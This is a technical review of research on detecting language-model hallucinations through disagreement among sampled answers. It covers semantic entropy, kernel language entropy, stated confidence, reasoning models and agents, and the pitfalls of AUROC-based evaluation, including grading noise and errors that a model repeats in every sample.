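The researchers compared semantic entropy with three other methods. Naive entropy applies the same formula to the answer strings without grouping them by meaning. For P(True), the researchers showed the model its own ten answers, asked whether the most probable one was true, and measured the probability the model assigned to "true". The prompt included up to 20 examples with known results. For embedding regression, they trained a simple classifier on the model's final internal activations, using 400 questions with known answers.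 The table gives the average over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

| Method | AUROC | What it needs besides the question |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | Ten answers and their token probabilities |
| P(True) | 0.698 | Ten answers, graded examples and a token probability |
| Naive entropy | 0.691 | Ten answers and their token probabilities |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 | Internal activations and graded answers |

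The gap of almost 0.1 between semantic and naive entropy comes from the grouping, since both methods start from the same samples. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. Embedding regression did even worse when its training questions came from a different set than the test questions. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training.

Farquhar and colleagues also measured how much accuracy improves if a system declines to answer the most suspect questions. For example, a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right might decline 20, of which 16 would have been wrong. It then gets 56 of the remaining 80 right, or 70%. Semantic entropy also did better than the alternatives on this measure, averaged over all cut-offs for declining.

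They took the comparison with embedding regression as a sign that confabulations are a main category of errors. Embedding regression uses a trained classifier, which can in principle catch both consistent and arbitrary errors, yet it did worse than semantic entropy, which can catch only arbitrary ones. The argument is not very strong, because a simple classifier trained on 400 questions may miss consistent errors even if they are common.

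The 2024 AUROC figures describe only those six models, all long since superseded. Li and colleagues measured AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them newer than those six.

### Scoring the claims in a longer answer

Two paragraphs can agree on some claims and differ on others. Generating each sentence again doesn't solve this problem, because the new sentence may be about something else. One version of a biography might mention a person's family where another describes their profession. That variation reflects uncertainty about the order of the facts, not about the facts themselves.

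Farquhar and colleagues get around this by turning each claim back into questions, in five steps:

1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions to which the claim might be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three more times, as briefly as possible.
4. The algorithm computes the discrete semantic entropy of those three answers together with the original claim.
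5. The claim's score is the average over its six questions.

Suppose a biography says that someone was born in Leeds, and one question about this claim is "Where was she born?" If the three new answers are "Leeds", "Leeds" and "York", then counting the original "Leeds" gives one group of three answers and one group of one, and the entropy is 0.56. The maximum for four answers is 1.39, which the algorithm also assigns if more than half of the answers are refusals such as "unknown".

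The questions are the main source of error. If five questions get consistent answers and the sixth is so vague that all four answers to it differ, the average entropy is 0.23, even though the model may have no uncertainty about the claim. Asking six questions limits the effect of a bad one but takes more computation.

The grouping rule is also looser here. Two answers count as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This would group "1998" with "1 October 1998", which the stricter rule did not do. But the result can then depend on the order of the answers. If "1998" comes first, both "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998" can join its group, although they contradict each other. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "3 March 1998" starts its own group.

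To test the method, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but no extensive coverage elsewhere. The biographies contained 150 claims, and the researchers judged 45 of them false. Checking each claim took six questions with three new answers per question, for a total of 2,700 answers, or almost 130 per biography.

Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than two other methods: asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true, and a version of P(True) that asked a similar question ten times and used the share of "yes" answers. It also gave the best accuracy when a system rejected only the most suspect claims, but P(True) was slightly better once the system rejected more than about a fifth of the claims. These results are encouraging, but the sample was small, and claims from the same biography are not independent of each other.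 *SeSE* (2025), which tests a rival method for long texts, objects that the procedure adds assumptions and needs more computation as the number of samples grows.

### Answers that partly agree

Semantic entropy places any two answers either in the same group or in different ones. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) object in *Kernel Language Entropy* that this discards information. "Apple" and "Granny Smith" are closer in meaning than "apple" and "house", but semantic entropy separates both pairs equally.

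Their method replaces the groups with a table of similarities, a matrix $K$ with one row and one column for each answer. They scale it so that the entries on its diagonal add up to 1, and then take the entropy of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, a quantity that physicists know as the von Neumann entropy:

$$\mathrm{KLE}(x) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i$$

Suppose five of ten answers give the full date of the BSkyB launch and five give only the year. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they are of the same kind and $s$ if they are not. The matrix then has two nonzero eigenvalues, $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. If $s = 0$, the entropy is 0.69, the same as for two separate groups. It falls to 0.56 at $s = 0.5$, 0.33 at $s = 0.8$, and zero at $s = 1$. An uncertain judgment about whether the two kinds of answer mean the same thing therefore shifts the score gradually instead of making it jump.

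Nikitin and colleagues proved that their measure includes semantic entropy as a special case, in which any two answers count as either the same or entirely different. In their preferred version, an entailment model scores the similarity of each pair of answers in both directions, giving 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. These scores define a network of answers, which a standard formula called the heat kernel turns into the matrix. The method needs no token probabilities.

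They tested it on 12 models and the same five question sets, with ten answers per question. The AUROC figures for LLaMA 2 Chat 70B follow.

| Question set | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| NQ | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| SQuAD | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| SVAMP | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Kernel language entropy matched or beat both other methods on every set, though most of these figures have a margin of error of about 0.03. The results also cast doubt on the ranking in *Nature*, because P(True) beat semantic entropy on four of the five sets. Semantic entropy averaged only 0.70, well below the 0.78 to 0.81 that Farquhar and colleagues reported. The two teams shared two members and used the same sampling settings, but Nikitin and colleagues grouped answers with DeBERTa instead of GPT-3.5 and graded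 them with Llama 3 8B instead of GPT-4. Those choices may account for much of the difference. If so, the quality of the models that group and grade answers matters about as much as the formula.

Two recent variants compare answers by their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that related texts get similar numbers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) uses the distances between embeddings to form groups and then computes entropy as before. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) instead measures finer degrees of similarity. Using embeddings avoids running an entailment model on every pair, but contradictory answers can have similar embeddings. For example, "It opened in 1931" and "It opened in 1932" differ by only one digit but can't both be true. In McCabe and colleagues' comparison with human labels, embedding-based groups agreed with the annotator on 66% to 82% of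 pairs where answers had several meanings, slightly less often than the entailment judges did.

### Meanings that ten samples miss

Every additional sample requires another run of the model. Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer, and suggest that about five samples are enough. Later researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict semantic entropy from the model's internal activations in a single run. Others have tried to extract more information from the samples.

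Small samples make the entropy look too low. In the museum example, the true entropy is 1.28, but the discrete score from ten random samples averages only about 1.11, mainly because some meanings don't appear. The least likely year, with a probability of 0.1, is missing from about 35% of runs. Ecologists have the same problem when they use the few animals they have caught to estimate how many species live in a forest, and several of the remedies come from their field.

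One remedy starts with the meanings that appear exactly once. If $f_1$ of $n$ samples have a meaning that no other sample shares, then $f_1/n$ is an estimate of the probability that the next sample will bring something new. The remaining probability, $\hat{C} = 1 - f_1/n$, is the estimated coverage. The Chao–Shen estimator scales down each observed share $\hat{p}_i$ by the coverage and then corrects for meanings that a sample of this size would probably miss:

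$$\hat{H} = -\sum_i \frac{\hat{C}\hat{p}_i \ln(\hat{C}\hat{p}_i)}{1-(1-\hat{C}\hat{p}_i)^n}$$

The denominator is the chance that a meaning with that probability appears at least once in $n$ samples, so rarer meanings get more weight. For groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1 answers, the coverage is 0.9 and the estimate is 1.45. This is too high, because the sample happened to contain all four possible years. The estimator can reduce the error on average, but it can't show whether a particular sample is complete.

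McCabe and colleagues refined the coverage estimate by combining it with Lin and colleagues' soft count of meanings. They tested five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on four question sets, and compared estimates from ten samples with a reference value from 100. The combined estimate had a smaller average squared error than both the discrete score and the Chao–Shen estimate. For Llama 3.1 8B on BioASQ, for example, its error was 0.80, compared with 1.68 for the discrete score. Full semantic entropy, which uses token probabilities, underestimated the reference value much as the discrete score did.

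A more accurate entropy estimate does not necessarily detect many more errors. In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) compared several estimators on five models and six question sets. Five corrected estimators, including their own, beat both versions of semantic entropy at flagging wrong answers, but the average AUROCs of the five differed by no more than about 0.0006. Lin and colleagues' soft count, which does not estimate entropy, performed best. As McCabe and Huang point out, AUROC measures ranking, so a correction that raises every score without changing the order does not improve it. If all ten samples agree, the Chao–Shen and SENECA estimates are both zero, as is the uncorrected estimate.

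Besides replacing counts, token probabilities can reduce the number of samples needed. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses Bayesian methods to estimate the unknown distribution over meanings, starting from a broad range of possibilities and narrowing it with each sample. Token probabilities help narrow the range because a meaning must be at least as probable as all the distinct sampled strings that express it combined. If the model gave a single string a probability of 0.95, for instance, at most 0.05 is left for all other meanings combined, and no further sample is needed to show that the entropy is low.

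The algorithm keeps sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so it draws more samples for harder questions. On average, it matched the AUROC of the methods in *Nature* with 59% as many samples. It needs access to token probabilities and some training questions to learn how many meanings to expect. Ciosek and colleagues found it useful even with one sample, where the discrete score is always zero.

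## How well disagreement separates right answers from wrong ones

In the 2024 *Nature* experiments, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, but the models answered in a single sentence. Many current models are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Del and colleagues tested whether disagreement still points to errors in these models. They compared it with a signal that takes less compute, stated confidence, which is the figure a model writes when asked how sure it is.

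### Votes and stated confidence

The three models were gpt-oss-20b from OpenAI, Qwen3-30B-A3B from Alibaba and DeepSeek-R1-8B. Each model answered the questions in 17 tasks ten times and gave a confidence out of 100 with every answer. Most of the tasks were multiple-choice. To test smaller samples, Del and colleagues repeatedly picked two, five or eight of the ten answers at random and averaged the results.

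Their agreement score is the vote share of the most common answer. Their combined score averages that share with the mean confidence of the samples that gave that answer. If two samples both answer A, with confidences of 90% and 70%, the vote share is 1, the mean confidence is 0.8 and the combined score is 0.9. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
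|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

STEM here excludes mathematics, and the humanities group includes law, business and psychology. Voting across eight samples ranked answers better than a single stated confidence in every field, but the gain was small outside mathematics and required eight samples instead of one. Combining votes and stated confidence over two samples worked better than using either signal alone over eight.

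The mathematics column averages only three tasks, and one of them, the AIME competition, has 60 problems. On AIME, a single stated confidence scored 0.664 and eight votes scored 0.900. On the other two tasks, both methods average about 0.74, while the combined score over two samples averages 0.82. Almost all of the advantage of votes over a single stated confidence in mathematics therefore comes from AIME, but the benefit of combining the signals does not depend on it.

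Combining vote share with stated confidence helps partly because two samples can only agree or disagree. The vote share is therefore either 1 or 0.5, which leaves most questions tied, and stated confidence can order the questions within each group. For a score with just two values, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between how often it flags wrong answers and how often it flags right ones. The AUROC of 0.706 in mathematics therefore means that the two samples disagreed 41 percentage points more often when the chosen answer was wrong.

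The two signals also flag partly different questions. Their rankings correlated weakly at two samples and more strongly at eight, so combining them helped less at eight. The exact weights hardly mattered as long as both signals were included. The exception was law, where stated confidence was not much better than chance (0.574) and eight votes (0.668) beat the combination over two samples (0.654).

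### What long reasoning does to disagreement

Del and colleagues also ran gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort, with the same total number of tokens for each. On mathematics, physics and psychology questions, agreement between sampled answers was a markedly weaker signal of correctness at high effort, while the model's stated confidence remained a strong one.

They suggest that a long chain of thought may already contain much of the variation that would otherwise appear between samples. A model that answers immediately may give A on one attempt and B on the next, whereas one that reasons at length can produce both within a single chain of thought and may settle on the same one every time.

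A simplified calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model's quick answers are A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, so that two of them disagree 48% of the time. Suppose also that each long chain makes 25 independent attempts with the same odds and reports the most common result. A chain then reports A about 85% of the time, and two chains disagree only 26% of the time. This makes the model more accurate if A is right, but if A is wrong, the model is wrong more often and its samples disagree less. Attempts within a real chain are not independent, so this is only an illustration.

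The comparison used the same weights at both settings, so the amount of reasoning is the likely cause, but it did not show what happened within the reasoning chains. Results also vary by model. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, disagreement among eight answers sampled from Qwen3-30B-A3B gave an AUROC of only 0.597, probably because the model nearly always repeated its answer. DeepSeek-R1-8B, sampled at the same temperature of 0.6, reached 0.767.

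### Lower scores in other tests

Four other evaluations from 2026, all of which measured semantic entropy, had weaker and more mixed results. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested seven reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, the newest of which was GPT-5.4. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used the older and much smaller Mistral-7B, and Cherif used even smaller models.

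| Models | Questions | Samples | AUROC of semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven reasoning models | Three multiple-choice sets | 10 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | Seven sets, from short facts to summaries and handwritten cheques | 10 (20 for cheques) | 0.48 to 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | Seven sets, including yes-or-no and unanswerable questions | 5 or 20 | 0.60 |
| Four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters | Three sets of 50 questions | 5 | 0.53, after reversing the score |

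The highest figure comes from multiple-choice questions, where a program can compare answers exactly. It falls within the range of 0.71 to 0.79 that Del and colleagues found with eight votes, mostly on the same kind of question.

The way answers were grouped explains part of GPT-5.4's low scores. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, so two summaries that differed in a single figure could count as having the same meaning. On a set of financial summaries, semantic entropy scored 0.492, no better than guessing, while a graded measure that used the same similarities without forming groups scored 0.750. On the cheques, the two measures scored 0.500 and 0.774. The samples did differ, but grouping them discarded the differences. The graded measure was also unreliable, scoring only 0.468 on the summaries and 0.581 on the cheques with the older GPT-4.1-mini.

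Some kinds of question produce little disagreement even when the model doesn't know the answer. Two blind guesses at a yes-or-no question agree half the time, so agreement is weak evidence of knowledge. Bera and colleagues found that when a question had no answer, Mistral-7B usually made one up instead of refusing, and showed no uncertainty when it did.

Cherif found that the smallest models' answers varied more when they were right than when they were wrong. Cherif attributes this to wrong answers converging on common misconceptions, while correct answers were framed in several ways. The raw AUROC was therefore 0.473, which Cherif raised to 0.527 by reversing the score. The higher figure is not evidence that the method worked, because choosing the direction after seeing the correct answers can turn any result below 0.5 into one above it. A score based on how much the claims in five samples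 overlapped reached 0.638. Asking the models to rate their own claims did best, at 0.688.

Stated confidence also compared well with disagreement in tests by Pandey and colleagues, where a single stated confidence scored 0.745, slightly more than semantic entropy over ten samples. They improved on both by combining stated confidence with a ratio based on the words in the model's reasoning. The ratio is the number of hedges, such as "maybe", divided by one plus the number of checks, such as "let me verify". Reasoning with four hedges and one check scores 2, and two more checks would lower that to 1. They put the ratio and stated confidence on a common scale and added them, which scored 0.790 from a single response. The method needs access to the reasoning or a summary of it, and it did poorly on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose short summaries contained few usable words.

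### When a sample is a whole trajectory

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as web search. Its final answer depends on everything it did before, so sampling another answer means running the whole task again. The record of one run is called a trajectory.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave agents difficult research questions and ran each one eight times at temperature 1. They used two large open-weight models and three question sets. Discrete semantic entropy over the eight final answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.84. The confidence that the agent stated at its last step had an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.92 and needed only one trajectory. Disagreement did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, while stated confidence did better on the two web-browsing sets.

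These scores are higher than most of those for single answers, which suggests that disagreement remains useful when the task is long. Repeated searches can also return different pages, so some of the variation may come from the tools and not from the model. Sampling several trajectories takes considerable computation. On BrowseComp, one of the web-browsing sets, trajectories averaged about 32 steps, so eight of them take roughly 250 steps for one question.

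Disagreement between final answers also can't be measured until the trajectories have finished. Li, Yu and colleagues looked for an earlier warning in stated confidence and token probabilities, but no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a trajectory, and stated confidence reached 0.85 only at the end. They attribute this to agents changing direction, which happened in 87% of BrowseComp trajectories. Low confidence in a search that the agent later abandons is a poor predictor of whether its final answer is right.

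In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number.

### How many samples

Additional samples help less and less. In mathematics, the AUROC of agreement rose from 0.706 with two samples to 0.761 with five and 0.794 with eight. Going from two samples to eight raised the combined score's AUROC by 0.042 in mathematics and about 0.02 in the other fields. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens per sample, so six more samples take a lot of computation for a gain of that size.

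A measure of spread can keep rising as samples are added, even after it has stopped being much use for ranking. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) groups programs that behave the same way and computes the entropy of the groups. For GPT-4o on 175 programming problems, average entropy rose from 1.22 with five samples to 2.23 with 30, and then grew much more slowly. A threshold chosen for five samples would therefore flag far too many answers at 30. Correcting for meanings that the samples missed can reduce this effect, and *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) finds that such corrections improve error detection most when there are few samples.

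Another way to save money is to take extra samples for only some questions. Cherif proposed sending the 40% of questions that looked least risky to a small entailment model, which needs no extra samples, and using five samples for the rest. This would cut the cost by a factor of about 1.7 compared with using the best method for every question, but Cherif estimated that it would lower the AUROC from 0.688 to at most about 0.634.

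### The sampling temperature

Temperature affects how much sampled answers disagree. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) explains that the entropy of the next token falls to zero as the temperature approaches zero and rises to its maximum as the temperature grows without limit.

The table shows the chance that two samples disagree on the museum question and on a question the model knows well. The museum question's answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1, and the other question's four one-token answers have probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

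| Temperature | Well-known question | Museum question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | less than 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | less than 0.01 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the sampled answers to the museum question usually agree as much as the answers to the other question. Both sets of answers disagree almost equally at 5. The museum question has the higher chance of disagreement at every temperature, but a handful of samples can show the difference only when it is large. In this example, any temperature between about 0.5 and 1 would work.

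In tests of Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) found more hallucinations with low semantic entropy at temperature 0.5 than at 1, so the lower setting hid some of the disagreement. Between 0.6 and 1, however, temperature can have very little effect on how well disagreement separates right answers from wrong ones. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on TriviaQA, *Small Updates, Big Doubts* (2026) reports semantic entropy AUROCs of 0.816 at temperature 0.6, 0.826 at 0.8 and 0.821 at 1. SelfCheckGPT gained slightly more, rising from 0.842 to 0.874.

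The best setting also depends on how the model was trained. Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to give more varied answers, note that answers from instruction-tuned models may vary little even when the models are uncertain. Raising the temperature can increase variation, but some of it will be noise. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends calibrating the sampling settings, because too much diversity inflates entropy and too little can hide real inconsistencies.

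### Errors in the grading

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels that mark answers right or wrong. Researchers often assign these labels automatically, by comparing words or embeddings with a reference answer or by asking another language model to judge. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that common grading methods disagreed substantially, and that the choice of grader changed which detector appeared best.

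Random mistakes pull every detector toward 0.5. If each label has a probability $p$ of being flipped, their formula gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-2p)\,\mathrm{AUROC} + p$$

If half the answers are wrong and 10% of labels are flipped, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.85 appears to score 0.78. If only 20% of the answers are wrong, the same noise lowers the apparent score to 0.73, because nearly a third of the answers labelled wrong are actually right.

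Systematic mistakes are worse, since they can favor one detector over another. Reference answers in these tests are often one or two words long. A grader that measures word overlap may mark a long correct answer wrong, and any score that rises with length will then look like a good detector. Ielanskyi and colleagues tested answer length itself as a detector. It was among the three best methods in 31% of comparisons when they averaged over several language models as judges, and in 56% when they chose the grader that made it look best. Choosing the grader in the same way raised one version of semantic entropy from 12.5% to 33%. A new detector should therefore at least beat answer length under a grader that its developers did not pick to suit it.

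Results also vary with the judge. With a single language model as judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC could reach 0.04, and using four judges roughly halved it. Many published differences between methods are smaller than 0.04. In the comparison by Nikitin and colleagues, for instance, kernel language entropy led P(True) by 0.02 or less on four of five question sets.

Faulty labels matter most among the answers a detector trusts most, because real errors are rare there. Pandey and colleagues found 1,384 responses whose reasoning contained no hedging, and automatic grading marked 54 of them wrong. They checked those 54 by hand and found only eight real errors. In 30 cases the answer key was wrong or the format did not match, and in the other 16 the question was ambiguous.

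### Scores that come from the choice of questions

Pooling several question sets can make a detector look better than it is. Bera and colleagues trained a classifier on 31 features, including semantic entropy and the similarity between answers to a question and answers to its paraphrase. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 on all seven sets together. When they trained and tested it on one set at a time, it scored between 0.54 and 0.75.

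Error rates ranged from 27% in the set of yes-or-no questions to 85% in the set that required several steps of reasoning. Judging by the listed set sizes and error rates, a detector that gave every question in a set the same score would have an AUROC of about 0.78 on the pooled data if it could recognize the sets, even though it could not tell right answers from wrong ones within any of them. Bera and colleagues rescaled their features within each set, which makes this shortcut harder to use but does not rule it out. The smaller amount of training data may also have lowered the scores within single sets. The study's labels came from embedding similarity, which is another reason for caution about both the 0.81 and the 0.60 for semantic entropy alone.

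AUROC is also less reliable when error rates are very high or very low, because it then depends on a small number of right or wrong answers. Cherif's models got 93% of the questions wrong in one set and 2.5% in another, or five of 200 answers. Claim overlap had an AUROC of 0.93 on the second set, the highest for any method on any of the three sets, but each of the five errors accounts for a fifth of that score.

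### From AUROC to a working threshold

A service that uses a detector has to choose a threshold and act on the answers that score above it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a threshold flags 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Right answers | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

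The detector flags 120 wrong answers and 160 right ones, so most of the flagged answers are right. Among the 720 unflagged answers, 80 are wrong, which is an error rate of 11%, compared with 20% for all answers.

To find the AUROC that corresponds to this, assume that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions with the same variance. Flagging 60% of one group and 20% of the other puts the two averages about 1.095 standard deviations apart. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

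$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.095}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.78$$

This is close to the result from eight votes in mathematics. The correspondence is rough because real scores from a few samples take only a few values and do not follow a normal distribution.

Under the same assumption, a threshold that flags only 5% of right answers catches 58 errors with 40 false alarms, and about 16% of the unflagged answers are wrong. A threshold that flags 1% of right answers catches about 22 errors with eight false alarms. Reducing the error rate among unflagged answers to 5% would require flagging about 680 of the 1,000 answers, roughly 500 of them right.

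AUROC averages over all these thresholds, so detectors with the same AUROC can behave very differently at the threshold that matters. For example, two detectors might each give only a yes-or-no flag. The first flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, as before, and the second flags 42% and 2%. Both have an AUROC of 0.70, because each one's two rates differ by 40 percentage points. On the same 1,000 answers, the second detector catches 84 errors instead of 120 but raises 16 false alarms instead of 160. A team with little time for review would probably prefer it. For this reason, Pawar and colleagues also report the share of errors caught at false-alarm rates between 1% and 15%.

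The same problem appears in the results of Pandey and colleagues. Their method had a clearly higher AUROC than semantic entropy (0.790 against 0.741). But the accuracy of the answers left after declining the most suspect ones, averaged over all cut-offs, was almost the same (0.8992 against 0.8988). This average gives more weight to the most trusted answers because they remain at almost every cut-off, whereas AUROC gives every pair of a right and a wrong answer the same weight.

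AUROC also doesn't depend on how many answers were wrong to begin with. In *LProp*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored fixed answers from agents by the semantic entropy of ten additional trajectories. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the AUROC was 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.75 for Qwen3-8B, but Qwen2.5-7B made more mistakes. Even after the riskiest 30% of answers were rejected, only 70% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 81% for Qwen3-8B.

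The same threshold can therefore be useful in one setting and useless in another. Suppose it still flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, but the error rates are those of Cherif's most extreme sets. If 25 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 15 of them and 195 right answers, so 93% of its flags are mistaken. If 930 are wrong, nearly every flag is correct, but 87% of the unflagged answers are also wrong.

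## Agreement on wrong answers and disagreement over right ones

AUROC is a single score for all the answers in a test, so it does not show which errors a detector misses. A detector based on disagreement cannot catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time. It also raises false alarms when a question has several right answers, because the samples then differ even though none is wrong.

### Errors that never vary

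Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model repeats it in every sample. When the greedy answer to a question is wrong, they draw 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 and test whether all 16 entail one another. If even one differs in meaning, they classify the error as inconsistent.

A model can repeat a wrong answer like this even when the answer's probability is below 1. Ten samples all give the wrong answer 35% of the time if its probability is 0.9, and 74% of the time if it is 0.97. A low temperature makes repetition more likely still. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.9 at temperature 1. Fifteen samples then all repeat the error 21% of the time at that temperature, but 83% of the time at 0.5. So some of the errors that Tan and colleagues counted as self-consistent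 would probably have varied at a higher temperature.

They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. For each model and question set, they built one test whose errors were all self-consistent and another with the same number of inconsistent errors, then added an equal number of right answers to both. The table gives average AUROCs over the eight combinations. For P(True), they asked the model about a single answer without showing it any others. Each probe classifies answers as right or wrong from the model's internal activations.

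| Method | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that vary and between 0.36 and 0.54 on errors that repeat. The second range is low partly because repeated errors are defined by their lack of disagreement. If every repeated error has zero entropy, it ties with the right answers that also have zero entropy and ranks as less suspect than the other right answers, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. Under that assumption, the lowest AUROC means that about 27% of the right answers showed some disagreement. Values slightly above 0.5 are possible if the ten samples used to compute the entropy differed from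 the 15 used to classify the errors.

The definition explains the other rows less easily. Token probability is closely related to agreement, so some decline was likely. But probes use much more information than the sampled answers, and they weakened too. Repeated errors apparently resemble right answers in the model's internal states as well as in its text.

Tan and colleagues also counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of a larger model's errors. For example, if a small model makes 40 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors per hundred questions, and a larger model makes 10 of each, the self-consistent share rises from a fifth to a half.

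Estimates of how common these errors are can look contradictory because they use different denominators. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B gave identical answers in ten runs for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets are wrong. Both could be true of the same model. If it made 600 errors and repeated 72 of them every time, and also gave 100 unanimous right answers, then 12% of its errors would be unanimous and 42% of its unanimous answers would be wrong. A detector that relies on disagreement would miss those 72 errors, and a user who trusted every unanimous answer would be misled 42% of the time.

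Agreement between samples is less trustworthy on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed tests that 53 people in a graduate course had run on OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question at temperature 1. One of the two question sets, GPQA Diamond, has graduate-level science questions with four options each. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those. The larger model was more consistent, but the two were about equally accurate overall. A minority of the questions may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, which would inflate the error rates.

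Part of this agreement was on the option letter rather than the content of the answer. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the content of the most common answer stayed the same for only 35% of questions with gpt-4.1-mini and 56% with gpt-4.1. Changing the order of the options can therefore expose guesses that repeated sampling of one fixed prompt does not. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the error rate among gpt-4.1-mini's high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

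### Asking a different model

A second model may not make the errors that the first one repeats. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues used this to build a cross-model probe. They run the question and the first model's answer through a second model, called the verifier, and train a probe on the verifier's activations. The final score combines the two probes:

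$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\, s_{\text{answerer}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{verifier}}$$

They choose the weight $\lambda$ on separate validation questions. The verifier generates nothing, so the check takes a single pass. The check raised the average AUROC on repeated errors from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes trained on the same question set, and from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other set.

The improvement may come from the verifier's greater knowledge rather than from its errors being independent of the answering model's. On SciQ, the AUROC for detecting Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors rose from 0.825 to 0.879 with Llama 3.1 70B as the verifier, and to 0.869 with Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B. The best weight for Qwen2.5-72B was 1, so the smaller model's own probe added nothing. Two 3-billion-parameter verifiers raised the AUROC by only 0.01 and 0.02.

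The 9.6% figure comes from a single pair of models and counts only cases where the second model gives the same wrong answer in every sample. Studies that used looser standards, mostly with multiple-choice questions, found far more overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. With three wrong options per question, random choices would match a third of the time. The models matched substantially more often, especially if they were accurate or came from the same developer. In Ding's comparison, gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten, compared with about five expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of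 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

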